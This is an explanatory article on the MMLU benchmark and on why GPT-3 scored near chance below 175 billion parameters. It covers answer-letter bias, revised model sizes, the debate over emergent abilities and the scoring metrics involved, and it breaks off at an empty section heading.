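# MMLU's finding that GPT-3 scored near chance except at 175 billion parameters

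## What the 2020 MMLU paper tested and what it found

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a test for language models, made up of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test and reported results for the models of the day, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-3, then a few months old. Three of the four GPT-3 models scored about 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing. The fourth, by far the largest at 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9 percent. Later writers used this contrast as a leading example of an "emergent ability", one that is absent in small models and present in large ones.

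A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. Amodei wrote in *Dario Amodei Press Statement* that OpenAI had set out to build a language model ten times larger than any before it, and the larger size came with a new way of using such models. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved examples of a task into the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters. The older method, fine-tuning, changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of the task, often thousands of them. Many of the MMLU results depend on which method was used.

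### How the test works

Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Five questions per subject serve as solved examples, 1,543 are for tuning, and the remaining 14,080 make up the test. Models were already close to human level on tests of common sense, so Hendrycks and colleagues chose material that people have to study. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, got 34.5 percent right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would get 89.8 percent.

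Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reproduces a complete prompt from the US foreign policy section. The prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions, with answers, on that subject, followed by the question "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The options are that it (A) damaged support for the American economic model, (B) caused anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis, (C) raised support for American leadership under Obama, and (D) reduced use of the dollar. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:". In the few-shot version, up to five questions from the same subject come first, each with the correct letter filled in.

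The model now assigns a probability to every possible next token. The scoring code compares only four of them, "A", "B", "C" and "D", and takes the most probable as the model's answer. Here the right letter is A. If the model gives A a probability of 4 percent, each of the other three letters 3 percent, and other tokens the remaining 87 percent, its answer is still marked correct. Hugging Face gives an example in which the model gets full credit even though the word "Zygote" is more probable than any of the letters.

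In this lettered format, the code always extracts a letter, so no model can fail by not answering. A model that has learned neither the subject nor the format will score around 25 percent, the chance level for four options. A score of 25 percent therefore does not show which of the two was missing.

### The GPT-3 scores

OpenAI sold access to four GPT-3 models under the names Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Hendrycks and colleagues called them Small, Medium, Large and X-Large and assigned each a parameter count. The accuracies below are percentages from few-shot prompting.

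| Model | Size given in the paper | Humanities | Social science | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (Ada) | 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| Medium (Babbage) | 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Large (Curie) | 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| X-Large (Davinci) | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The pattern also held with no solved examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" setting). The smaller models stayed at around 25 percent and the largest got about 37.7 percent, so its lead over guessing was roughly two thirds of what it was with examples.

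The result stood out against those from older tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, even the small GPT-3 models score well above chance, and scores improve fairly steadily with model size. On MMLU, only the largest model scores clearly above chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 might have memorised the questions from the web. If it had, it should have scored best on the subjects where it assigned the question text the highest probability. Instead, the correlation was negative, at −0.43 without examples and −0.56 with them. GPT-3 may still have memorised individual questions, but memorisation is unlikely to explain a 19-point lead.

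Davinci averaged 43.9 percent, but its scores varied widely by subject. It scored 69 percent in US foreign policy and 26 percent in college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects were heavy on mathematics or calculation, and it did better in college medicine (47.4 percent) than in elementary mathematics (29.9 percent). When prompted with the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, it spelled out the rule correctly, but it gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. The 175-billion-parameter model was therefore still near chance in several subjects, and the improvement at that size did not extend across the whole test.

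### How near is near chance?

A program that picks letters at random will average 25 percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of a deviation due to luck, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*) for *n* questions, or about 0.36 percentage points for 14,080 questions. Davinci's 43.9 percent is around fifty standard errors above 25, far too many to attribute to luck. Babbage's 24.9 is about what random guessing would produce. But Ada's 25.9 and Curie's 26.0 are both more than two standard errors above 25, which looks like a tiny amount of real skill.

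It probably isn't, because random letters are the wrong comparison. The right answers are not spread evenly over the four letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) includes a count of the answer key for the released test set, which has 14,042 questions. Read as scores, its figures give the accuracy, in percent, of a program that chooses the same letter every time:

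| Always answering | Humanities | Social science | STEM | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 22.9 |
| B | 24.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
| C | 27.1 | 23.8 | 25.9 | 24.4 | 25.5 |
| D | 24.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 26.9 |

A program could score anywhere from about 23 to 27 percent overall without reading the questions. All three smaller GPT-3 models scored in that range.

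Sampling noise does not explain the social science scores of two of the smaller models. That discipline has 3,077 questions, so the standard error is about 0.8 points. Ada's 30.9 percent is more than seven standard errors above the 25 percent expected by chance, and Babbage's 21.6 percent is more than four below it. Knowledge is also a poor explanation, since it cannot account for a score below chance, and it would be odd for the smallest model to know some social science that the next two did not.

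A preference for one letter would explain both Ada's and Babbage's social science scores. A model that nearly always chose D in social science would score about 31.1, and one that nearly always chose A would score about 21.7. Ada and Babbage scored almost exactly those values.

Weak models do tend to favor one answer letter. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, gave MMLU to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, without solved examples. It answered nearly every question correctly when the answer was A and nearly every other question incorrectly, scoring 23.1 percent overall. When they rearranged the options so that A was never correct, its score dropped to 0.7 percent. They did not test whether adding five solved examples to the prompt would remove this bias. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, suggests it would not for models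 that score at chance. With no examples, one such model mostly chose D, another C and a third B. Adding examples removed most of the bias in models with some grasp of the test, but not in the chance-level ones.

Still, this is only a possible explanation for GPT-3. The published GPT-3 table gives only accuracies, not how often each model chose each letter. Choosing the same letter every time also doesn't fit the other columns. In STEM, a model that always answered D would have scored 28.9 percent, but Ada scored 26.0, and a model that always answered A would have scored 21.4 percent, but Babbage scored 25.6. Any preference for one letter would have to vary between subjects. That is plausible because each subject has its own five examples in the prompt, but only the models' original answers could confirm it.

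### Small models that did better

The paper also shows that some small language models could score above chance on MMLU in 2020, even though the smaller GPT-3 models scored near it. UnifiedQA is a family of models that other researchers made by fine-tuning Google's T5 on existing question-answering datasets, none of them MMLU. It scored 29.3 percent with 60 million parameters, 43.7 percent with 3 billion, and 48.9 percent with 11 billion. (An early version of the paper has 38.5 percent for the 3-billion model.) The 60-million model beat the three smaller GPT-3 models, and the 3-billion model roughly matched Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, at about a sixtieth of its size.

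The method for UnifiedQA was slightly different, because the model writes out an answer, which was then matched to the option that shared the most words with it. The plain 11-billion-parameter T5 was also tested, with few-shot prompting, and got 24.8 percent. So two models with the same architecture and number of parameters scored 24 points apart, and the better one had extra training on questions and answers. The comparison doesn't show whether that training helps so much by adding knowledge or by teaching the model to handle the questions.

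Some models scored only slightly above chance even after fine-tuning. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 32.4 percent. RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-xxlarge, which both have fewer than 250 million parameters, got 27.9 and 27.1 percent after fine-tuning on MMLU questions outside the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the two smaller models' scores as exceeding chance, "though barely", and even that may overstate ALBERT's result, since answering D every time scores 26.9 percent.

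The most direct comparison of the two model sizes came later, on the leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues keep with the test's code. A fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored 43.2 percent, less than a point below the 175-billion-parameter model with few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning the larger model raised its score to 53.9 percent. When both were fine-tuned, the larger model scored about eleven points higher, but the smaller one was still well above the 25 percent expected by chance.

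The finding concerns GPT-3 under few-shot prompting. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes size as "a key component for achieving strong performance" but "not the only important factor". The paper also questions whether bigger models would solve the test. By the scaling estimates of the time, a model ten times larger needed roughly five times more data, and there is far less writing about obscure branches of knowledge than about everyday matters. A side experiment on the professional law questions gave little reason for optimism about specialised data either. RoBERTa scored 32.8 percent after fine-tuning on about 2,000 additional law questions, and 36.1 percent when it was first trained further on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases.

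Later results have gone against the paper's caution on this point. Its own leaderboard later included DeepMind's Chinchilla, which scored 67.5 percent with 70 billion parameters. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running MMLU Pro, a harder successor to the test, on new models because scores had saturated, with the best at 92.38 percent (*MMLU Pro*, 2026).

### How large were the smaller models?

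The parameter counts in the GPT-3 table were assumptions. OpenAI had described GPT-3 models of eight sizes but had not said which it sold under which name. Hendrycks and colleagues matched Ada, Babbage and Curie to 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the three sizes just below the largest.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried to work out the sizes from the models' behaviour. OpenAI had published scores for each GPT-3 size on several standard tests, so the group ran the commercial models on the same tests and looked for the nearest match. On HellaSwag the accuracies, in percent, were these:

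| Commercial model | Its score | Size assumed in the MMLU paper | OpenAI's score for that size | Nearest match | OpenAI's score for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4 | 2.7 billion | 62.8 | 350 million | 43.6 |
| Babbage | 54.5 | 6.7 billion | 67.4 | 1.3 billion | 54.7 |
| Curie | 68.5 | 13 billion | 70.9 | 6.7 billion | 67.4 |
| Davinci | 78.1 | 175 billion | 78.9 | 175 billion | 78.9 |

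On HellaSwag, Ada's and Babbage's scores differ from those of models of their assumed sizes by 13 to 19 points, far too much to attribute to differences in how the two groups ran the test. Curie's size is less clear from HellaSwag than from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Curie's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on LAMBADA is 4.00, the same as the 6.7-billion-parameter model's, while the 13-billion model's is 3.56. EleutherAI warned that this was not "ironclad evidence", since OpenAI might have been altering its commercial models all along.

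OpenAI seems to have confirmed the least certain part. A thread on the company's user forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes a list in which OpenAI matched its research models with the closest commercial ones. The list gives Davinci 175 billion parameters, Curie 6.7 billion and Babbage 1 billion, and omits Ada. The user who posted it suspected a mistake because another paper gave the same higher numbers that Hendrycks and colleagues used, so the misreading had evidently spread. The list is quoted second-hand, and the "closest" models may not be identical. But it agrees with test scores that EleutherAI obtained independently, and the correction is about as firm as it can be without full disclosure from OpenAI.

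The fine-tuning comparison still holds after the correction, because the 60-million-parameter UnifiedQA is smaller than Ada (350 million) and the 3-billion-parameter version is smaller than Curie (6.7 billion). But the correction does change what we can infer about size from the GPT-3 scores. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models up to 13 billion parameters were at chance, but by the corrected sizes, the largest GPT-3 model they tested below 175 billion had only 6.7 billion. That leaves a 26-fold gap where the paper had a 13-fold one. The only model they tested inside that gap with few-shot prompting was the 11-billion-parameter T5, which belongs to a different family.

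## The claim that the ability appears only above a certain model size

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that better-than-random accuracy had "emerged" with the newest large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made "emergent" a technical term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. With few-shot prompting, they count an ability as emergent if models score at random up to some scale and well above random beyond it.

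Scale can mean the number of parameters or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs for the largest GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens.

The definition does not require a sudden change. A score that rose gradually from 25 percent at 7 billion parameters to 44 percent at 175 billion would satisfy it. But Wei and colleagues also claim that performance stays near random until "a certain critical threshold of scale", and that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. Most of the dispute over MMLU is about these two further claims.

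### How MMLU became a standard example

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues made the first prominent use of MMLU in this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that large models improve predictably on average, while particular skills can appear abruptly. One of their three examples was the MMLU score of Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. They noted a similar but smaller effect in GPT-3.

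Gopher is the cleaner case because Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, trained six models of 44 million to 280 billion parameters on the same data, for 300 billion tokens each, to isolate the effect of scale. The second largest has 7.1 billion parameters, so "under 6 billion" is slightly off. The largest model did far better than the second largest in some subjects, scoring 70.8 percent against 27.1 in college biology, but it did slightly worse in abstract algebra, scoring 25.0 percent against 28.0.

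Wei and colleagues then plotted GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla (a later DeepMind family) on one chart. Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less, which corresponds to roughly 10 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did far better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could imply that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires scaling past this threshold, at least for models without an external memory. The chart covers only few-shot prompting, so it omits UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters that beat GPT-3.

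"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists the "emergent scale" for the MMLU average as 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. The same table lists 280 billion parameters for 26 MMLU subjects (Gopher) and 70 billion for 30 subjects (Chinchilla). These figures are the sizes of particular models that scored well, so the rise could have begun anywhere between each of those sizes and that of the next smaller model in the same family.

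Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later counted 51 MMLU subjects as separate abilities, crediting 44 to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, seven to the 7-billion-parameter version and none to GPT-3. The seven probably reflect noise more than knowledge. Some subjects have only 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of over four points. Gopher models with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer also reached 38.4 percent in high school statistics, 33.7 in government and politics, 33.3 in macroeconomics, 33.2 in microeconomics and 32.5 in psychology. All five subjects are among the seven, so by the same standard they would have "emerged" at a fifth of the size or less. Four of the five are social sciences, where a model could get such scores just by favouring the letter D.

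Two articles that the paper's authors wrote for a general audience make stronger claims than the paper itself. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Wei and a co-author, Stanford HAI, 2022) and *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, Google's research blog, 2022) both describe MMLU as "college-level exams", though it includes elementary mathematics and many high school subjects. Both also say that performance surges at a "specific scale threshold".

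Wei and colleagues wrote in their paper that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better training data might let it appear with less compute or fewer parameters. They said they were not claiming that any specific scale was required. The Google article reduced this to the weaker point that the scale can differ between tasks and models, and ended with the question of whether better training could unlock such abilities without more scale. The Stanford article included only a similar question. A later Windows on Theory blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, reprinted the charts from Ganguli and colleagues and stated that we don't know how to predict where the rise will come, but also discussed whether the jump was an artefact of scoring.

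### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the emergence reading of MMLU goes like this:

1. *Small models score at chance.* This is true of the smaller GPT-3 and Gopher models under few-shot prompting. It is false of small models after fine-tuning, as UnifiedQA showed.
2. *A chance score means that the ability is absent.* Critics of the answer format deny this, since a model might know the answer and still fail to pick the right letter.
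3. *Much larger models score well above chance, so they have the ability.* Few people dispute this, if "the ability" means answering MMLU questions.
4. *So the ability appears at some threshold of size, and the small models could not have foretold it.* Critics of the scoring reply that right-or-wrong accuracy hides gradual progress, which might have allowed a forecast. Two further objections concern the threshold itself: the tested models are too far apart to show one, and models of the same size get very different scores.

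Forecasters underestimated how quickly MMLU scores would rise. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports that 73 competitive forecasters had on average expected the best score to be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Gopher reached 60.0 in December 2021 and Chinchilla 67.6 in March 2022. But the forecasters had to predict the progress of the whole field, including what companies would spend and what training methods they would find, so their error is weak evidence about what someone could have extrapolated from a series of small models.

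### Too few models to show a threshold

In each of the three families on the chart, the first model well above chance is much larger than the last one near chance. The GPT-3 row uses the corrected sizes. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford comparison of 30 models, lists the same sizes for Ada and Curie.

| Family | Last model near chance | Next model tested | Increase in parameters | Increase in training compute | Score of next model |
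|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | 26-fold | 26-fold | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39-fold | 43-fold | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10-fold | 66-fold | 67.6 |

With the corrected sizes, the chart has no MMLU scores for models between 7.1 and 70 billion parameters. Any improvement in that range, whether fast or slow, would look like a jump, so the apparent jump of all three in the same place is much less impressive than it looks.

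Among the GPT-3 models, Curie scored 26.0 percent and Davinci 43.9, a difference of 17.9 points. Davinci has about 26 times as many parameters as Curie, which is 1.42 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 26.1 ≈ 1.42), so a steady rise of 17.9 / 1.42 ≈ 12.6 points per tenfold increase fits both scores exactly. At that rate, a 13-billion-parameter model would score about 30 percent and a 70-billion one about 39. If the ability instead appeared abruptly at 100 billion parameters, both would score about 26. Hendrycks and colleagues had no GPT-3 model whose score could distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI did train a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, but none between that size and 175 billion.

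The line doesn't fit smaller models, though. At 1.3 billion parameters it would predict 17 percent, well below chance, but Babbage, which is about that size, scored 24.9 percent. So the GPT-3 scores support a curve that is flat at first and then rises, but they don't show that the rise is sudden.

Another problem with the Chinchilla gap is that model size and training data increased together, so the difference of about 40 points reflects both. According to the figures Wei and colleagues list, the 7.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 199 billion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.34 trillion.

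Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained models at Meta with 6.7, 13, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, which scored 35.1, 46.9, 57.8 and 63.4 percent on MMLU. Each model is about two to two and a half times the size of the one before, and the gains shrink from 11.8 points to 10.9 and then 5.6. There is no sign of an abrupt jump in the range of sizes that the earlier families skipped. But the smallest LLaMA model is already ten points above chance, so these results don't show the size at which scores first rise above chance.

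Google's PaLM family includes a model of intermediate size. Touvron and colleagues list the family's MMLU scores as 25.4 percent at 8 billion parameters, 53.7 at 62 billion and 69.3 at 540 billion, with all three models trained on the same number of tokens. The first step is a gain of 28 points for an eightfold increase in size, more than twice the slope of the GPT-3 line. PaLM is therefore better evidence than GPT-3 for a fairly sharp rise. But the family has no model between 8 and 62 billion parameters, so its scores don't show the shape of the rise.

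### Models of the same size with different scores

Models of similar size score differently, which would not be expected if a certain number of parameters produced the ability. The table orders models by size. The compute figures come from Wei and colleagues, except those for LLaMA, which come from the formula above.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute (10²² FLOPs) | MMLU (percent) |
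|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 35.1 |
| PaLM-8B | 8 | 780 | 3.7 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | 1,000 | 7.8 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-62B | 62 | 780 | 29 | 53.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1,400 | 55 | 63.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 56 | 67.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 31 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 55 | 60.0 |

Chinchilla and Gopher are the best-controlled comparison because DeepMind trained both with the same compute. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher by 7.6 points on average, scoring higher in 51 of the 57 subjects and lower in four. LLaMA-13B scored three points above GPT-3 with less than a thirteenth of the parameters and a quarter of the compute.

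Training compute predicts MMLU scores better than model size does. LLaMA-65B, Chinchilla and Gopher used almost equal amounts of compute, and their scores lie within eight points of each other despite a fourfold range in parameters. But LLaMA-7B scored ten points above chance, while PaLM-8B, which is close to it in both size and compute, scored at chance. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, may be a better predictor because it reflects both size and data.

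These scores come from different laboratories that used different prompts. Rae and colleagues' prompt began by describing "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI", and its solved examples gave the text of the right answer as well as its letter. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) warns that such differences make published MMLU scores hard to compare. LLaMA-13B's three-point lead over GPT-3 might disappear if both models were given the same prompt, but prompting is much less likely to explain why LLaMA-13B scored more than twenty points above chance.

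*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which tested models under one procedure, similarly reports that larger models within a family were reliably more accurate, but that the number of parameters was "a poor predictor" across families. OPT-175B, Meta's openly released model of GPT-3's size, scored about ten points lower on MMLU than the best open model in the study. When the researchers tracked the best score among models up to each size, they saw jumps on many tests near 12 and 50 billion parameters. They traced these jumps to two models that were trained differently, one of them specifically to handle prompts better, and concluded that size was probably not the cause.

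### What the training data contribute

MMLU tests knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so it matters what a model has trained on as well as how much. Gopher and GPT-3 both trained on 300 billion tokens and score almost the same on HellaSwag (79.2 and 78.9 percent), but Gopher scores 16 points higher on MMLU. Books made up 27 percent of Gopher's training mixture and 16 percent of GPT-3's, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Gopher does better on MMLU in particular. They also suggest that LLaMA-65B may trail Chinchilla because it trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, compared with up to 2 terabytes for competing models. Nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without the books.

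The amount of training matters too. *GLM-130B* (2022), a paper on a Chinese model of the same name, reports that the model's MMLU score approached GPT-3's 43.9 percent after about 300 billion training tokens. The number of parameters stayed fixed during training, so size can't explain the improvement.

Data alone are not enough, however. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher was trained on the same book-heavy mixture as the large Gopher, for just as long, and stayed close to chance. Later small models have often done the same. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) gives few-shot scores of 26.6 to 28.1 percent for four models with about 3 billion parameters, and 26.0 percent for Falcon-RW-7B, which is about the size of LLaMA-7B. OPT-30B has more than four times as many parameters as Curie but did no better, at 26.1 percent. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) tested 435 tiny models, each trained on only 1 to 6 billion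 tokens, on 2,000 MMLU questions. Every one scored within five questions of 24.2 percent, because the letter they ranked first never changed. The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve is real and recurs in model families unrelated to GPT-3, but where it ends depends on the model.

### Does emergence need a fixed threshold?

Defenders of emergence can answer that they never tied it to one parameter count. Wei and colleagues argued against a fixed threshold in 2022, noting that on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They recommended viewing emergence as a function of "many correlated variables", and plotted MMLU scores against prediction error on Wikipedia text as well as against size and compute. On this view, LLaMA-13B is not a counterexample, because better training lowered the threshold,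 as they had said it might.

The reply rebuts the view that the ability requires 175 billion parameters, which is what the table entry and the popular articles suggest. It also leaves only a narrower claim, that within one family of models trained the same way, scores can stay at chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it. Gopher and PaLM support this claim better than GPT-3 does. But a threshold that changes with the training method gives little guidance about the next family of models. Judging by the model sizes on the 2022 chart, LLaMA-7B should have scored at chance. Its compute, 4 × 10²² FLOPs, falls in a gap where the chart had no MMLU scores.

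## Whether the jump comes from the way answers are scored

Even without a fixed threshold, the flat stretch in MMLU scores and the later rise need explaining. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such patterns result from researchers' choice of scoring rule. On this account, a model's predictions improve steadily with size, but a harsh rule gives no credit for most of the improvement, so the score looks flat and then jumps. The paper names too little test data as a secondary cause.

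### How exact-match scoring creates a jump

The argument is clearest for tasks in which the model writes out a whole answer. Suppose the answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a researcher gives credit only when every token is right, accuracy is about *p*^*L*. For a five-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Fully correct answers (percent) | Average number of wrong tokens |
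|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 32.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59.0 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, while the share of fully correct answers hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. Small tests make the jump look sharper. If a model has a *p* = 0.2 chance of getting each token right, it gets a five-token answer fully right one time in 3,125, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions.

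Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether scoring could explain such jumps in GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size. When they instead counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly, and when they generated more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above zero. In BIG-Bench, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice. They also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough metric.

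"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" did not test MMLU. Its closest evidence comes from multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in accuracy. The jump disappeared when the paper switched to the Brier score, which measures error using the probabilities a model gives to the options.

### Why multiple choice is different

On MMLU, the model's answer is a single letter, so *L* is 1 and the formula has no effect. Any distortion has to come from the rule that only the most probable letter counts. Here is an invented example of one question and three models:

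| Model | Correct letter | Strongest wrong letter | Each of the other two | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Large | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1 |

The medium model is much closer to the right answer than the small one but gets no credit for it. A continuous metric, which changes gradually with the probabilities, would show the progress.

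Wei and colleagues had already looked for such hidden progress in their 2022 paper. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models of up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to random, and measured the models' loss on the correct answers. The loss fell with model size on all six tasks, even where the scores stayed flat.

For the three multiple-choice tasks, though, they also plotted the wrong answers, and the log probabilities of right and wrong answers improved together. Both can improve, even though the probabilities must add up to 1, if larger models make less extreme guesses. Suppose a model gives 97 percent to a random letter and 1 percent to each of the other three. Its average loss on the correct letter is about 3.46. A model that gives every letter 25 percent has a loss of 1.39, but it is no better at picking the right answer. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale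 where the log probabilities of right and wrong answers began to diverge. So a falling loss on the correct answer is weak evidence that a model is learning to choose it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that metrics without partial credit were "at best an incomplete explanation", because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, including MMLU.

### Can an average over 14,000 questions hide progress?

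The invented example above concerns one question, but an MMLU score is an average over 14,042. Different questions should switch from wrong to right at different model sizes. If models were slowly getting better at all of them, some questions would be close to switching at any given size, and the average would rise gradually.

Even a slight preference for the correct answer would measurably raise the average score. Suppose a model's preference for each letter varies randomly from question to question, following a bell curve, and the correct letter gets a bonus of a tenth of a standard deviation. The model would then choose the correct letter 27.6 percent of the time. On a test of MMLU's size, that is about seven standard errors above the 25 percent expected by chance, so too little test data can't explain the flat average either.

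However, if a model strongly prefers D on every question, few questions are close enough for the bonus to change its answer. The 435 tiny models in *A Night at the LLM Zoo* behaved like this, and some of the smaller GPT-3 models may have too. Right-or-wrong scoring could therefore hide real progress on MMLU if letter preferences were strong enough. Checking the models' answer probabilities would show whether it did.

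### Direct tests on MMLU

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained their own models, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested each one repeatedly during training. They also did 28 smaller training runs, using models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens.

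All three long-trained models scored about 25 percent on MMLU until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the actual next token an average probability of about 11 percent (*e*^−2.2), using the geometric mean. The curve of score against loss was the same for models of different sizes. The 28 smaller runs all stayed close to chance, so on MMLU the evidence that size matters only through its effect on loss comes from just three models.

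This result also explains how a size threshold can appear and then move. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as *L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*, where *L*∞ is the lowest loss that more parameters can reach. Setting the loss to the threshold value *η* gives a critical size:

*N* = *N*₀ (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

With more training text, a smaller model can reach the same loss. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens. GPT-3's loss therefore can't be compared with 2.2.

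Right-or-wrong scoring also doesn't automatically produce a flat stretch. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and the reading test RACE, and scores on both improved from the start. The prompt for RACE was even similar to MMLU's. They suggest that MMLU is simply harder, since RACE supplies an article containing the information and MMLU doesn't.

They then replaced accuracy on MMLU with the probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, and saw the same turn at about the same loss. If strong letter preferences had been hiding steady progress, this probability should have been rising before that point.

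### Why a falling Brier score can mislead

The Brier score seemed to tell a different story, because it was already improving before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, counting the correct option as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25 percent scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

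on every question. A model that always puts 100 percent on A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. Neither model has read the question.

More generally, a model that gives the options the same probabilities *q* on every question will average ½ + Σ*q*². This is lowest, at 0.75, when all four probabilities are equal. MMLU's slightly uneven answer key lowers this minimum to about 0.749. A score that falls from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score on MMLU was no better than the 0.75 baseline until loss fell to the threshold.

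They raised the same objection to the LaMDA result. They thought the Brier scores in the 2023 paper looked too low and suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model beat those baselines. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident. This reading of the curves depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated, but the general point about the baseline doesn't.

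### Do easy and hard questions cancel out?

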